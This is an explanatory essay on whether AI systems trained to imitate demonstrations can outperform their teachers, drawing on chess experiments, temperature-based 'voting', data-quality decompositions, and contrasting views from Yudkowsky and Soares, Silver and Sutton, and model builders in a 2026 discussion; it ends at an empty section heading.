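# When AI Systems Outperform the Demonstrations They Learned From: Bounded Gain or Open-Ended Improvement?

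## What it means to exceed the demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy recorded examples of a task, without scoring how well the copied behaviour turns out. A chess model trained this way only on the games of weak players can play better than all of them. Does that show that it can keep improving? The question matters to people who forecast AI progress or test AI systems, because large language models are first trained to imitate human writing. When such a model scores higher than its sources, observers may disagree about whether the result is a statistical effect that has already reached its limit or the start of continued improvement.

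### Copying, sampling and scoring

The recorded examples are demonstrations, and whoever produced them, person or machine, is a teacher. A demonstration consists of pairs: a situation, and what the teacher did in it. In chess that means a position and a move; in text, the words so far and the next word. The system takes in the situation and assigns a probability to every possible next step. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the step the teacher really took receives more probability. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give the standard quantity that training makes as small as possible:

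$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here *s* is a situation, *a* is the teacher's action, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the system gave to that action, and *N* is the number of pairs. A move the system gave a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, and a move it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether a move helps to win, so predicting a teacher's blunder counts as a success. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the next-word training of language models is mathematically the same procedure, so results from chess are relevant to language models.

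In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe whether an imitator can outperform its teacher as a common point of confusion. They answer that an imitator is not in general meant to find better solutions than its teacher, and that the exceptions add some other mechanism to imitation.

One such mechanism is easy to overlook because it comes after training. The imitator assigns probabilities to moves, and the program then has to pick one. To do so, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the sampling temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three moves have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the program plays them in those proportions. The most probable move's share rises to about 0.66 at temperature 0.5 and above 0.99 at 0.1, and at 0 the program always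 plays that move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that sampling temperature can determine whether a model outperforms its teachers. They assume that every teacher faces the same mix of situations and supplies an equal share of the data. A perfect imitator then reproduces the average of the teachers' probabilities. At temperature 1, its average score is the average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the best teacher's. At low temperature, the imitator plays the move with the highest average probability. This amounts to a vote among the teachers, which can score higher than any one of them.

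In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead makes its own attempts, something grades them, and training makes the well-graded attempts more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also distinguish RL by its use of rewards on the model's own responses rather than demonstrations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used both methods on the same chess models. They first trained the models to predict moves in human games. After an intermediate stage on worked examples, they gave the models puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a complete correct solution and 0 for anything else. A solution with one wrong move earned nothing, even if that move was typical of human play. A limit that holds for copying human games need not hold for the puzzle stage, so it matters which method produced a gain.

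Chess studies usually report strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which only the gap between two players has a meaning. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected score of the stronger player is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Ratings come from results within one pool of players, so 1500 on a website and 1500 in a national federation are not the same strength. Zhang and colleagues use a close relative called Glicko-2, which also states how uncertain each rating is.

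### Better than whom?

Zhang and colleagues give the phrase "exceeding the best teacher" an exact form, under the name "transcendence":

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

The learner is $\hat f$, the teachers are $f_1$ to $f_k$, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the average reward over a chosen set of test questions. The learner's average has to be higher than the best single teacher's.

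Because that maximum is taken over scores on the whole test, the model is compared with a single teacher throughout. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and gives the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer. A model that answers cryptography questions like the cryptographer and legal questions like the lawyer will beat both on a mixed exam, even though it knows no more law than the lawyer. On an exam with only legal questions, it would have no advantage over the lawyer. The result can also change with the scoring rule, for instance between one attempt per problem and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

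Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four standards that a claim of superhuman performance might have in mind. Each question has a numerical answer *a*, person *i* (of *m* people) answers $\hat a_i$, and the error is the squared distance from the truth, averaged over questions (written E). The system's error must be no larger than:

- weak: the error of the average person, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathrm{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$
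- medium: the error of the averaged answer, $\mathrm{E}[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$
- strong: the error of the best person, $\min_i \mathrm{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$
- super-strong: the error left when the best person is chosen afresh for each question, $\mathrm{E}[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$

The strong standard is the same as exceeding the best teacher, except that it allows a tie. An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Three teachers and a system estimate the heights of four buildings, and the table gives each estimate minus the true height, in metres.

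| | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 | Building 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0 | +4 | −5 | +3 | 12.5 |
| Teacher B | +6 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 11.0 |
| Teacher C | −3 | +2 | 0 | +5 | 9.5 |
| Averaged answer | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Closest teacher on each building | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1.0 |
| System | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 1.75 |

The average teacher's error is 11, so the system, at 1.75, passes the weak standard. It also beats the averaged answer (2.5) and the best teacher (9.5). It fails the super-strong standard, where the threshold is 1, because on every building the closest teacher is at least as close to the truth as the system. The system still beats every teacher overall because each teacher is badly wrong on some building, while the system is not badly wrong on any.

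As Cunningham notes, either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet. In this example, the averaged answer is much harder to beat than the best teacher. If teacher A had been right about all four buildings, the best teacher would have been harder to beat.

Cunningham argues that reducing noise and pooling expertise are enough to meet any of the lower three standards. To meet the super-strong standard, a system must also infer answers that lie between what different people know, start from better assumptions about the world, or exploit knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. This standard is also hard to test, because many benchmarks treat human judgement as the correct answer, and a system cannot do better on them than the people who define what is correct. Most readers probably understand "the model outperforms experts" in the super-strong sense, but the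 claim may be true only in the other three.

### Three meanings of data quality

Belkhale and colleagues criticize earlier work for using "data quality" interchangeably to mean the demonstrator's skill and how much of the space of situations the data covers. For the chess puzzle, how much the teachers' errors differ from one another matters at least as much.

The teachers' average level is the plainest of these. In the table it is an error of 11. The variety of their errors is a separate quantity, and an identity published by Krogh and Vedelsby in 1995, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) restates, connects the two:

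$$\text{error of the averaged answer} = \text{average error} - \text{variety}$$

Variety is the average squared distance between each teacher's answer and the averaged answer. In the table, it is 11 − 8.5 = 2.5. If all three teachers had instead overestimated every building by 3.3 metres, their average level would still be about 11, but the variety would be zero and averaging their answers would gain nothing. Since variety is never negative, the identity also implies that any system that meets the medium standard meets the weak one.

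The variety term does not contain the true answer, so an evaluator can compute it without an answer key. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of decomposition to many other measures of error, including some for classification, and variety is again subtracted from the other terms. Disagreement is not good in itself, because teachers who guess more wildly raise both the variety and the average error.

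Demonstrators can be inaccurate individually but varied in their errors, so judging them by accuracy alone can badly underestimate what their data can support. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on text from 100 artificial teachers, each of which had only a fifth of the facts right and made errors independently of the rest. The model got more than 80% of the queries right when it always gave its top answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the teachers.

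Coverage, the share of the task that the demonstrations include, sets a different limit. Where there are no demonstrations, the system has nothing to average and has to extrapolate. Gaps do the most harm in tasks with many steps, because errors build up. A small mistake takes a robot into a position that no demonstration contains, and its next action is then likely to be worse. In the bound that Belkhale and colleagues derive, a mismatch with the teacher is weighted in proportion to the number of steps remaining, so early mistakes count most. More coverage is not always better, because spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more situations leaves fewer for each. In the same study's experiments, a wider range of situations was not reliably associated with more success.

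### Bounded gain and open-ended improvement

With the three teachers in the table, the error from averaging stops falling at 2.5, however long training lasts. This is a bounded gain, an improvement over the teachers that stops at a level fixed by the data, the model or the feedback. Open-ended improvement continues with more training or compute and does not level off near the teachers' ability. A bounded gain can still be large, since a system may level off far above every teacher.

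A single score above the best teacher is consistent with both bounded gain and open-ended improvement. Both claims are also nearly impossible to refute unless they include a number, because someone who believes in a bound can raise it after every new record, and someone who believes in open-ended improvement can always ask for more compute.

Anyone claiming bounded gain should state the level at which the score will stop rising and specify the demonstrations, model, training method and feedback that stay fixed. The claim is false if more training under those conditions raises the score clearly past that level. Anyone claiming open-ended improvement should state a range, such as the next tenfold increase in compute, and the smallest gain they predict over it. That claim is false if the score stays flat while the test still has room to show a gain. A percentage of correct answers cannot pass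 100, so every curve on that scale eventually flattens. An Elo rating has no fixed maximum as long as there are opponents strong enough to measure against.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-ended" in another sense. It calls a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but become easier to predict as the observer studies more of the earlier ones. A system could meet this criterion of novelty without outscoring anyone. The paper's idea of a time horizon is still relevant here, though. It calls a system "finitely open-ended" if it meets the criterion up to some point, and gives the example of AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA's novelty began to plateau after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network were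 limited.

Where a bound exists, it is sometimes possible to predict it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the results of RL on language models with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of held-out problems solved after compute *C*, $R_0$ is the starting level, *A* is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the total gain has been reached, and *B* sets the steepness. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run, and it closely predicted the scores as the run continued to 100,000 hours. A model's measured ceiling depends on its training recipe, and a better recipe may raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimate of *A* from 0.52 to 0.61.

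Shen and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably identify the performance ceiling without a training run long enough to reach saturation. Cheng and colleagues tested this directly by fitting two curves to the same early results, an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, the performance of the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while that of the model trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. However, doubling the compute extends the run too little to judge by, and the mathematics-only model may only have been further from its ceiling.

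## Three views of what the gain signifies

When early results fit a plateau and a straight line equally well, people's predictions depend mostly on where they think the gain came from. Some researchers think the training data set a ceiling, so a model that outperforms its demonstrators has only removed errors from what they already knew. Others argue that learning to predict human records doesn't limit a model to human skill, because predicting a record can take more skill than writing it. Several leading reinforcement learning researchers think human data do limit a system, but that learning from outcomes lifts that limit.

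### The data as a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess models, draw a modest conclusion from them. They write that their results are not evidence of "novel abstract reasoning, but just denoising of errors". Denoising is the gain from the vote among teachers. The vote removes errors that differ from one teacher to the next, but it gives no reason to prefer a strong move that none of them would consider.

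Developers of language models follow imitation with other kinds of training, usually including RL. Applying the argument to these models therefore requires a further premise, that this later training mostly brings out what the model could already do. Two people who train such models described RL in roughly these terms in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), by the journalist Zhang, reports their remarks in Chinese with a partial transcript. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state before RL begins, so RL adjusts a strong starting point. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the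 company Baseten, said that RL changes a model's internal numbers very little, which protects what the model learned earlier but also limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

Arithmetic in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, supports O'Neill. A model can learn at most about 16 bits of information from one token, the word or word fragment it predicts at each step, because there are 50,000 to 100,000 tokens to choose from. The limit falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. If the model succeeds only 0.5% of the time, the verdict carries about 0.05 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong".

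Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from that single bit. Imitation trains the model to match every token of a worked solution, including accidents of wording, which obscure the few choices that mattered. RL's one-bit verdict depends only on whether the solution worked. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how useful a training signal is, and counting bits can't settle how much RL adds.

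The phrase "already there" is also too vague unless it comes with a number of attempts. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least some tiny probability, so in the loosest sense it already contains any proof that anyone will ever write. O'Neill described tasks on which a model's pass rate jumps from 0.5% to 90% during RL. At 0.5%, a thousand independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. That jump is therefore sharpening, which means raising the probability of solutions that the base model (the model before RL) could already produce. If the starting rate had been one in a trillion, no practical number of attempts would have found a solution, and the same jump would be expansion.

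Even pure sharpening, in which RL only makes known steps more reliable, could produce results that no teacher achieved. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, finishes about one task in 38,000. At 99% per step, it finishes more than a third of them. The data-ceiling view therefore rules out much less than it seems to, unless its holders also say how long a chain of familiar steps they would count as new.

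Not everything in the data is a product of human skill either. Text on the internet includes games between chess engines, instrument readings and experimental results. People typed or uploaded these records, but nobody could have worked them out in advance.

### Prediction without a human ceiling

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, bases his argument on records of this kind. (GPTs are the family of language models behind ChatGPT.) A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. The same asymmetry appears in more ordinary text. Scientists write a results section after the experiment, while the model has to guess the result. An author may spend hours on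 a paragraph that the model must predict as it goes along.

The argument also covers human mistakes, because it helps to know both the right answer and how a particular person thinks when predicting which mistake that person will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so well that she reproduces their errors, which doesn't show that she is equally prone to error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the argument its best-known historical example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. He never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used his data to show that the orbits are ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Now imagine an AI trained only on texts written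 up to 1601, which has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. The argument has four steps:

1. Some human records describe events that their writers could not predict.
2. A model's penalty on those records falls as it gets better at predicting the events themselves.
3. Training strengthens whatever inside the model lowers the penalty.
4. With enough training, the model will therefore learn things about the events that the writers didn't know.

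Another page on the site, *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, shows the mechanism on a single word. A doctor's report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, and the next word gives the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The model gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The actual word is "normal", so the model receives a penalty of about 1.6, which would have been smaller if it had given "normal" a higher probability. The doctor only had to read the laboratory result, but the model has to predict it, so training pushes the model to learn medicine.

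Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said that a model that predicts people well must have learned what makes them behave as they do, including their thoughts and ideas. One could then ask it what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, and it could extrapolate an answer from data about ordinary people. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

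Sutskever's version is weaker than the Brahe example in one respect. Training corrects the model's wrong guesses about Mars because Brahe's journal contains the planet's true position. But nothing corrects its guess about what a person wiser than everyone who has ever written would say, because no text contains that person's words. The model might answer like a good professor without increasing its training penalty. By November 2025, Sutskever was dividing the field's history into an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

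A model can also be good at prediction without performing the task well. A perfect predictor of weak chess players, sampled at temperature 1, plays like a weak chess player, whatever else it may have had to learn. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about safety, that a superhuman ability used only to predict human text would still produce human text. In the Mars example, predicting well is the same as performing the task well, because people want the prediction itself. Most tasks require a further step to turn the predictor's knowledge into performance, such as lowering the temperature, choosing a good prompt or training the model further.

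### Would lower the penalty, so will be learned?

The first two steps of the Brahe argument are hard to dispute. Kepler's work shows that Brahe's records contained more than Brahe knew. The move from the third step to the fourth is harder to defend, because training can strengthen only what has begun to form inside the model, and a skill that would lower the penalty may never begin to form.

A training objective can reward an ability that a model never learns. In Yudkowsky's own example of the primes, factoring large numbers would lower the penalty on the web page, but he says that GPTs obviously won't learn to do it. Other commenters argued more generally that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would minimise the penalty. In reply, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He was answering people who say that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text,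 and he meant only that nothing in the training objective stops at the human level. A defender of the essay argued that for a model with roughly human abilities, the penalty still falls as its ability increases. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the objective itself sets a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far any real model will improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate scientific progress. In an answer drafted in early 2025, they wrote that modern language models looked "not quite there yet", and a later note adds that AIs have since begun to do novel mathematical work.

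An older doubt was that the pressure would be too faint. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, recalled in the September 2026 discussion with Millidge and O'Neill that people at OpenAI in its early days didn't expect next-word prediction to produce intelligence. They thought the important parts of the text would make up too small a share of the penalty to stand out from the noise. If, for example, one word in a million records a planet's position, and knowing the laws of motion cuts the penalty on each such word by 3, the average penalty falls by only 0.000003. Schulman said the method worked anyway, and he counts the breadth of what models learned this way among the kinds of generalization that nobody had good reason to expect. This is evidence for the prediction view, though it comes from skills that many people have.

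Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, came close to running the Brahe experiment. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded each as a sequence of positions, and trained a model with 109 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

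The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like gravity. They gave it a few of the true forces on the planets as examples and trained it to predict the rest. On our solar system, with 1% of the forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They repeated this for the strength of the force across many simulated solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the model was implicitly following. In five samples, the program found five different nonsensical laws. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. The program found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions.

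A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests why. Vafa and colleagues took models that predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, yet the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. The models had learned just enough about the board to predict the next move. Something similar may have happened with the planets. If a model can already continue an ellipse almost perfectly, learning the law of gravity would barely improve its predictions.

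The orbit experiment supports the narrow form of the Brahe argument, because the model learned to predict positions without anyone giving it a formula. It counts against the ambitious form, in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an AI would have every reason to develop scientific insights that Brahe never could, because the model did not develop Newton's. They cite such studies as an example of where language models fall short.

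Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, its map of space was imprecise, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues found that when the number of bins doubles, a model needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally accurate map.

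Researchers gave the model plain numbers instead of symbols, added noise to its training inputs so that small errors did not compound when it continued an orbit, and limited how much of the past it could use. The model fitted an ellipse and extended it, as Kepler might have done, when it had a long stretch of the past to use, but computed something like Newton's forces when it had only a very short one.

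This preserves part of the prediction view, because the obstacle was in the setup and a general-purpose type of model could get past it. But Liu and colleagues shortened the model's memory because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two. This hint is much weaker than the law itself and might be useful in many fields, but it came from people who already knew the law. When nobody knows the answer, a person or an automated search has to find the right restriction without it. A lower possible penalty is therefore only one condition. The model must also be able to represent the idea easily, and there must be no simpler trick that does almost as well.

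### Feedback as the deciding factor

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a human world champion in 2016 after learning from a large library of human games. The example is awkward for them because AlphaGo also learned from the results of many games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see learning from self-play as the part that matters.

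Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently. They think imitation alone probably can't surpass people in many important subjects, for two reasons. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain the theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

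Silver and Sutton argue that adding rewards does not remove the ceiling if the rewards come from people judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert who rates a proposed cake recipe will mark down a good recipe that looks odd, and the system will learn to avoid it. If someone bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good, the system can learn that the recipe is good. Silver and Sutton call this second signal a grounded reward. It may still come from a person, as long as it measures what happened.

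Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to test its attempts. Data generated this way improve as the system improves. Silver and Sutton expect a strong system to quickly outgrow a fixed procedure for producing synthetic data, because the procedure does not improve with it.

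They also have an answer to Brahe, although they don't mention him. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond each, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and look at the results. A system without such contact with the world would become an echo chamber for existing knowledge.

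The two positions are closer than they look. Kepler ran no experiments on the planets, and Brahe's existing records were enough for him, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But those records were observations that Kepler could check an idea against, and this is the contact with reality that Silver and Sutton ask for. The remaining disagreement is about how much unused observational data the world's text contains, and whether training on next-word prediction will extract it. There was plenty of such data about the planets, but there may be none about the properties of a material that nobody has yet made.

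Silver and Sutton argue that the world outside games and proofs offers many measurable signals that could serve as grounded rewards, such as costs, exam results, crop yields and heart rates, and that a system could learn which of them to combine for a given user's goal. Some of these signals have an upper limit. Once a student gets full marks in a Spanish exam, for example, the exam gives no further signal to a system that learns from the marks. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement-learning systems never moved from closed, simulated problems to messy real ones, and that physical trials, such as those for a new drug, will still take time.

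O'Neill raised a deeper difficulty in the September discussion. Some research has a clear target that a system can optimise, but nobody can specify the target beforehand in the open-ended science that changes a whole field. His example was the origin of GPT, when researchers moved from solving games to predicting text, a jump he credits to human intuition. If he is right, outcome feedback can help a system make a lot of progress towards a goal that someone else still has to choose.

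Removing one limit also doesn't show that there are no others. Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curves and estimated ceilings came from reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, will test the purest form of the feedback view. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes a plan to scale up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data.

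Sutton's statements in 2026 combine parts of all three views. Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* ("Father of reinforcement learning: static data have hit their ceiling, and the next generation of AI will rely on experience"), reports a speech Sutton gave on 17 July at the World AI Conference. Sutton said that today's models mostly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge on their own. In his view, because they are trained to behave like people and receive no reward, they have no goals and no way to judge whether they are acting well. He thinks this approach has reached its limit. On Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any system or simulator that a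 system has to keep learning for as long as it runs.

Sutton agrees with those who see the data as a ceiling for language models, but he also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the human level is not a limit for machines in general. His description of language models fits the imitation stage of training better than it fits the models people now use, which developers also train on rewards. In 2025 Silver and Sutton themselves cited a language model trained this way, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an early sign of the change they wanted. A forecaster who quotes Sutton on the limits of "language models" should check which kind of training he means.

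### Where three model builders stood in September 2026

Patel opened the discussion by asking Millidge, Schulman and O'Neill what the most likely technical reason would be if 2036 arrived without superintelligence. Millidge imagined models that excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but whose skill doesn't carry over to the real world. He thought this unlikely, since RL already shows some of the required generalization. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so because of poor judgement or weak self-checking. It is hard to say how often the cycle will repeat. O'Neill wondered how far current methods are from the best learner that a chip could run. Earlier slowdowns ended when someone discovered a new method, and he could imagine progress flattening if current models can't discover the next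 one.

According to the journalist Zhang, Schulman also estimated that AI would take three to four years to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work that people can do on a computer, while Millidge estimated about five years and O'Neill five to ten.

Those dates are surprising because Millidge and O'Neill said RL mainly adjusts what is already in the model and adds little knowledge, which would not seem enough to surpass every expert. Part of the explanation is that neither of them treats the base model as fixed. Millidge said that if developers keep training the same base model indefinitely, its performance levels off at some point, which is why they eventually train a new one. He therefore expects bounded gain from each model and continuing improvement across successive models. People on either side could cite him if they don't specify whether the base model stays fixed.

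### The questions that divide the views

Much of the dispute is about five questions of fact. The answers below follow from the usual form of each view, though the people who hold it differ.

| Question | The data set a ceiling | Prediction has no human ceiling | Feedback decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does imitation add? | At most, the teachers' combined knowledge with the errors removed | More than that, wherever records depend on facts their writers couldn't predict | Competent human performance in many fields |
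| What extra signal is needed? | New or better data; rewards mostly bring out old abilities | None in principle, though current methods may need one | Outcomes in the world, measured after the fact |
| Does RL expand or sharpen? | It mostly sharpens | No commitment either way | It expands, if the rewards are grounded |
| Do gains compound? | No, they shrink as the data run out | They can continue while better prediction is still possible | Yes, because a stronger system generates better data |
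| Can results reach past what any person could do? | In speed, breadth and reliability | Yes, including new knowledge | Yes, but only with outcome feedback |

It is hard to tell how much imitation contributed to a finished language model, because its training combines several methods. Millidge's 80% figure, for example, refers to training on synthetic reasoning, but if the models that wrote this reasoning were trained with RL, some of the credit belongs to RL. Systems that learn only by imitating teachers of known strength provide clearer evidence.

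To find out which extra signal matters, researchers would have to hold the demonstrations and compute fixed and change only the source of the reward, for instance from an expert's opinion of a plan to the plan's result. The choice between expansion and sharpening depends on how many attempts the base model gets, which is why the pass@k studies matter so much in this debate.

Two observations from the September discussion are reasons for caution about compounding, and neither depends on a theory of intelligence. O'Neill said that a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier after hundreds of small updates by supervised fine-tuning (further imitation training) or by training on another model's judgement of its outputs. Schulman said that models narrow during RL, to the point of reusing the same themes and character names in their stories. A system that learns from its own attempts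 needs those attempts to vary, so this narrowing could prevent later gains even if each round of training succeeds by its own measure.

People are most likely to misunderstand each other on the last question. IBM's Deep Blue beat its programmers at chess by doing some of the things they tried to do, such as looking ahead through possible moves, but much faster and more accurately. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this as a model for how an AI could surpass people in other fields. It argues that even if an AI doing new mathematics is merely applying human techniques more tenaciously, that is one way for students to exceed their masters. Someone who believes in a data ceiling could accept all of this and still call the result a recombination of what people knew. The result could count against their view only if they had said beforehand what kind of solution the data could not have supported.

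## What imitation alone can add

Chess provides unusually clear evidence about imitation because both the players being imitated and the trained model can be rated. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model on games by players rated below 1000, another on games by players below 1300 and a third on games by players below 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not give it board positions, the rules, the players' ratings or any indication of which moves were good.

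### Three caps and one playing strength

Zhang and colleagues rated the models using Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They first had three weakened levels of Stockfish play against bots on Lichess, which gave those levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. If a model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

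At temperature 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model capped at 1300 also reached about 1500, and the model capped at 1500 only matched its best teachers. The gain over the best teacher therefore shrank as the cap rose, from more than 400 points to about 200 and then to zero.

A lead of 450 points is large, but all three models ended up close to the mean Lichess rating, which is 1525 according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). The experiment shows imitators overtaking weak players but not strong ones.

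Zhang and colleagues also graded individual moves from 100 games that the 1000-capped model played against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For every move the model made at temperature 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 from the same position and used Stockfish to compare them.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top three | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
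|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |

On an average move, the low temperature raises the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from a few positions, some of which gain more than 5 points, as you would expect if the low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders. The play is still weak, since a third of the model's moves fall outside Stockfish's top five.

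### Why the vote needs a low temperature

Suppose one move in a position is good and two others are tempting blunders. Player A chooses the good move 40% of the time and one of the blunders 60% of the time. Player B also chooses the good move 40% of the time, but chooses the other blunder the rest of the time. A model that imitates both players equally well assigns a probability of 40% to the good move and 30% to each blunder. At temperature 1 it plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, but at temperature 0 it always plays the good move.

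In this "vote", the imitator averages how often the players choose each move, which helps because their blunders don't coincide. It does better than a show of hands, in which each player would name a single favourite and both would name a blunder.

At temperature 1, a perfect imitator can only match its teachers' average score, and more data or a larger network can't change that. If a real imitator beats all its teachers at temperature 1, one of the assumptions must have failed. For example, the strong players may have supplied more of the data in the positions they understood best.

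The voting effect can also occur with only one teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator sampled at a low temperature outperforms a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. The imitator then plays as the teacher would without the random choices.

The theory fits chess imperfectly because it assumes that every teacher could face every situation. After about 15 moves, nearly every position in the data occurs only once, so the data records only one player's choice there. The model has to infer what other players would have done from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues show that it groups positions by who is winning, which suggests how it might make that inference.

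### How shared mistakes limit the vote

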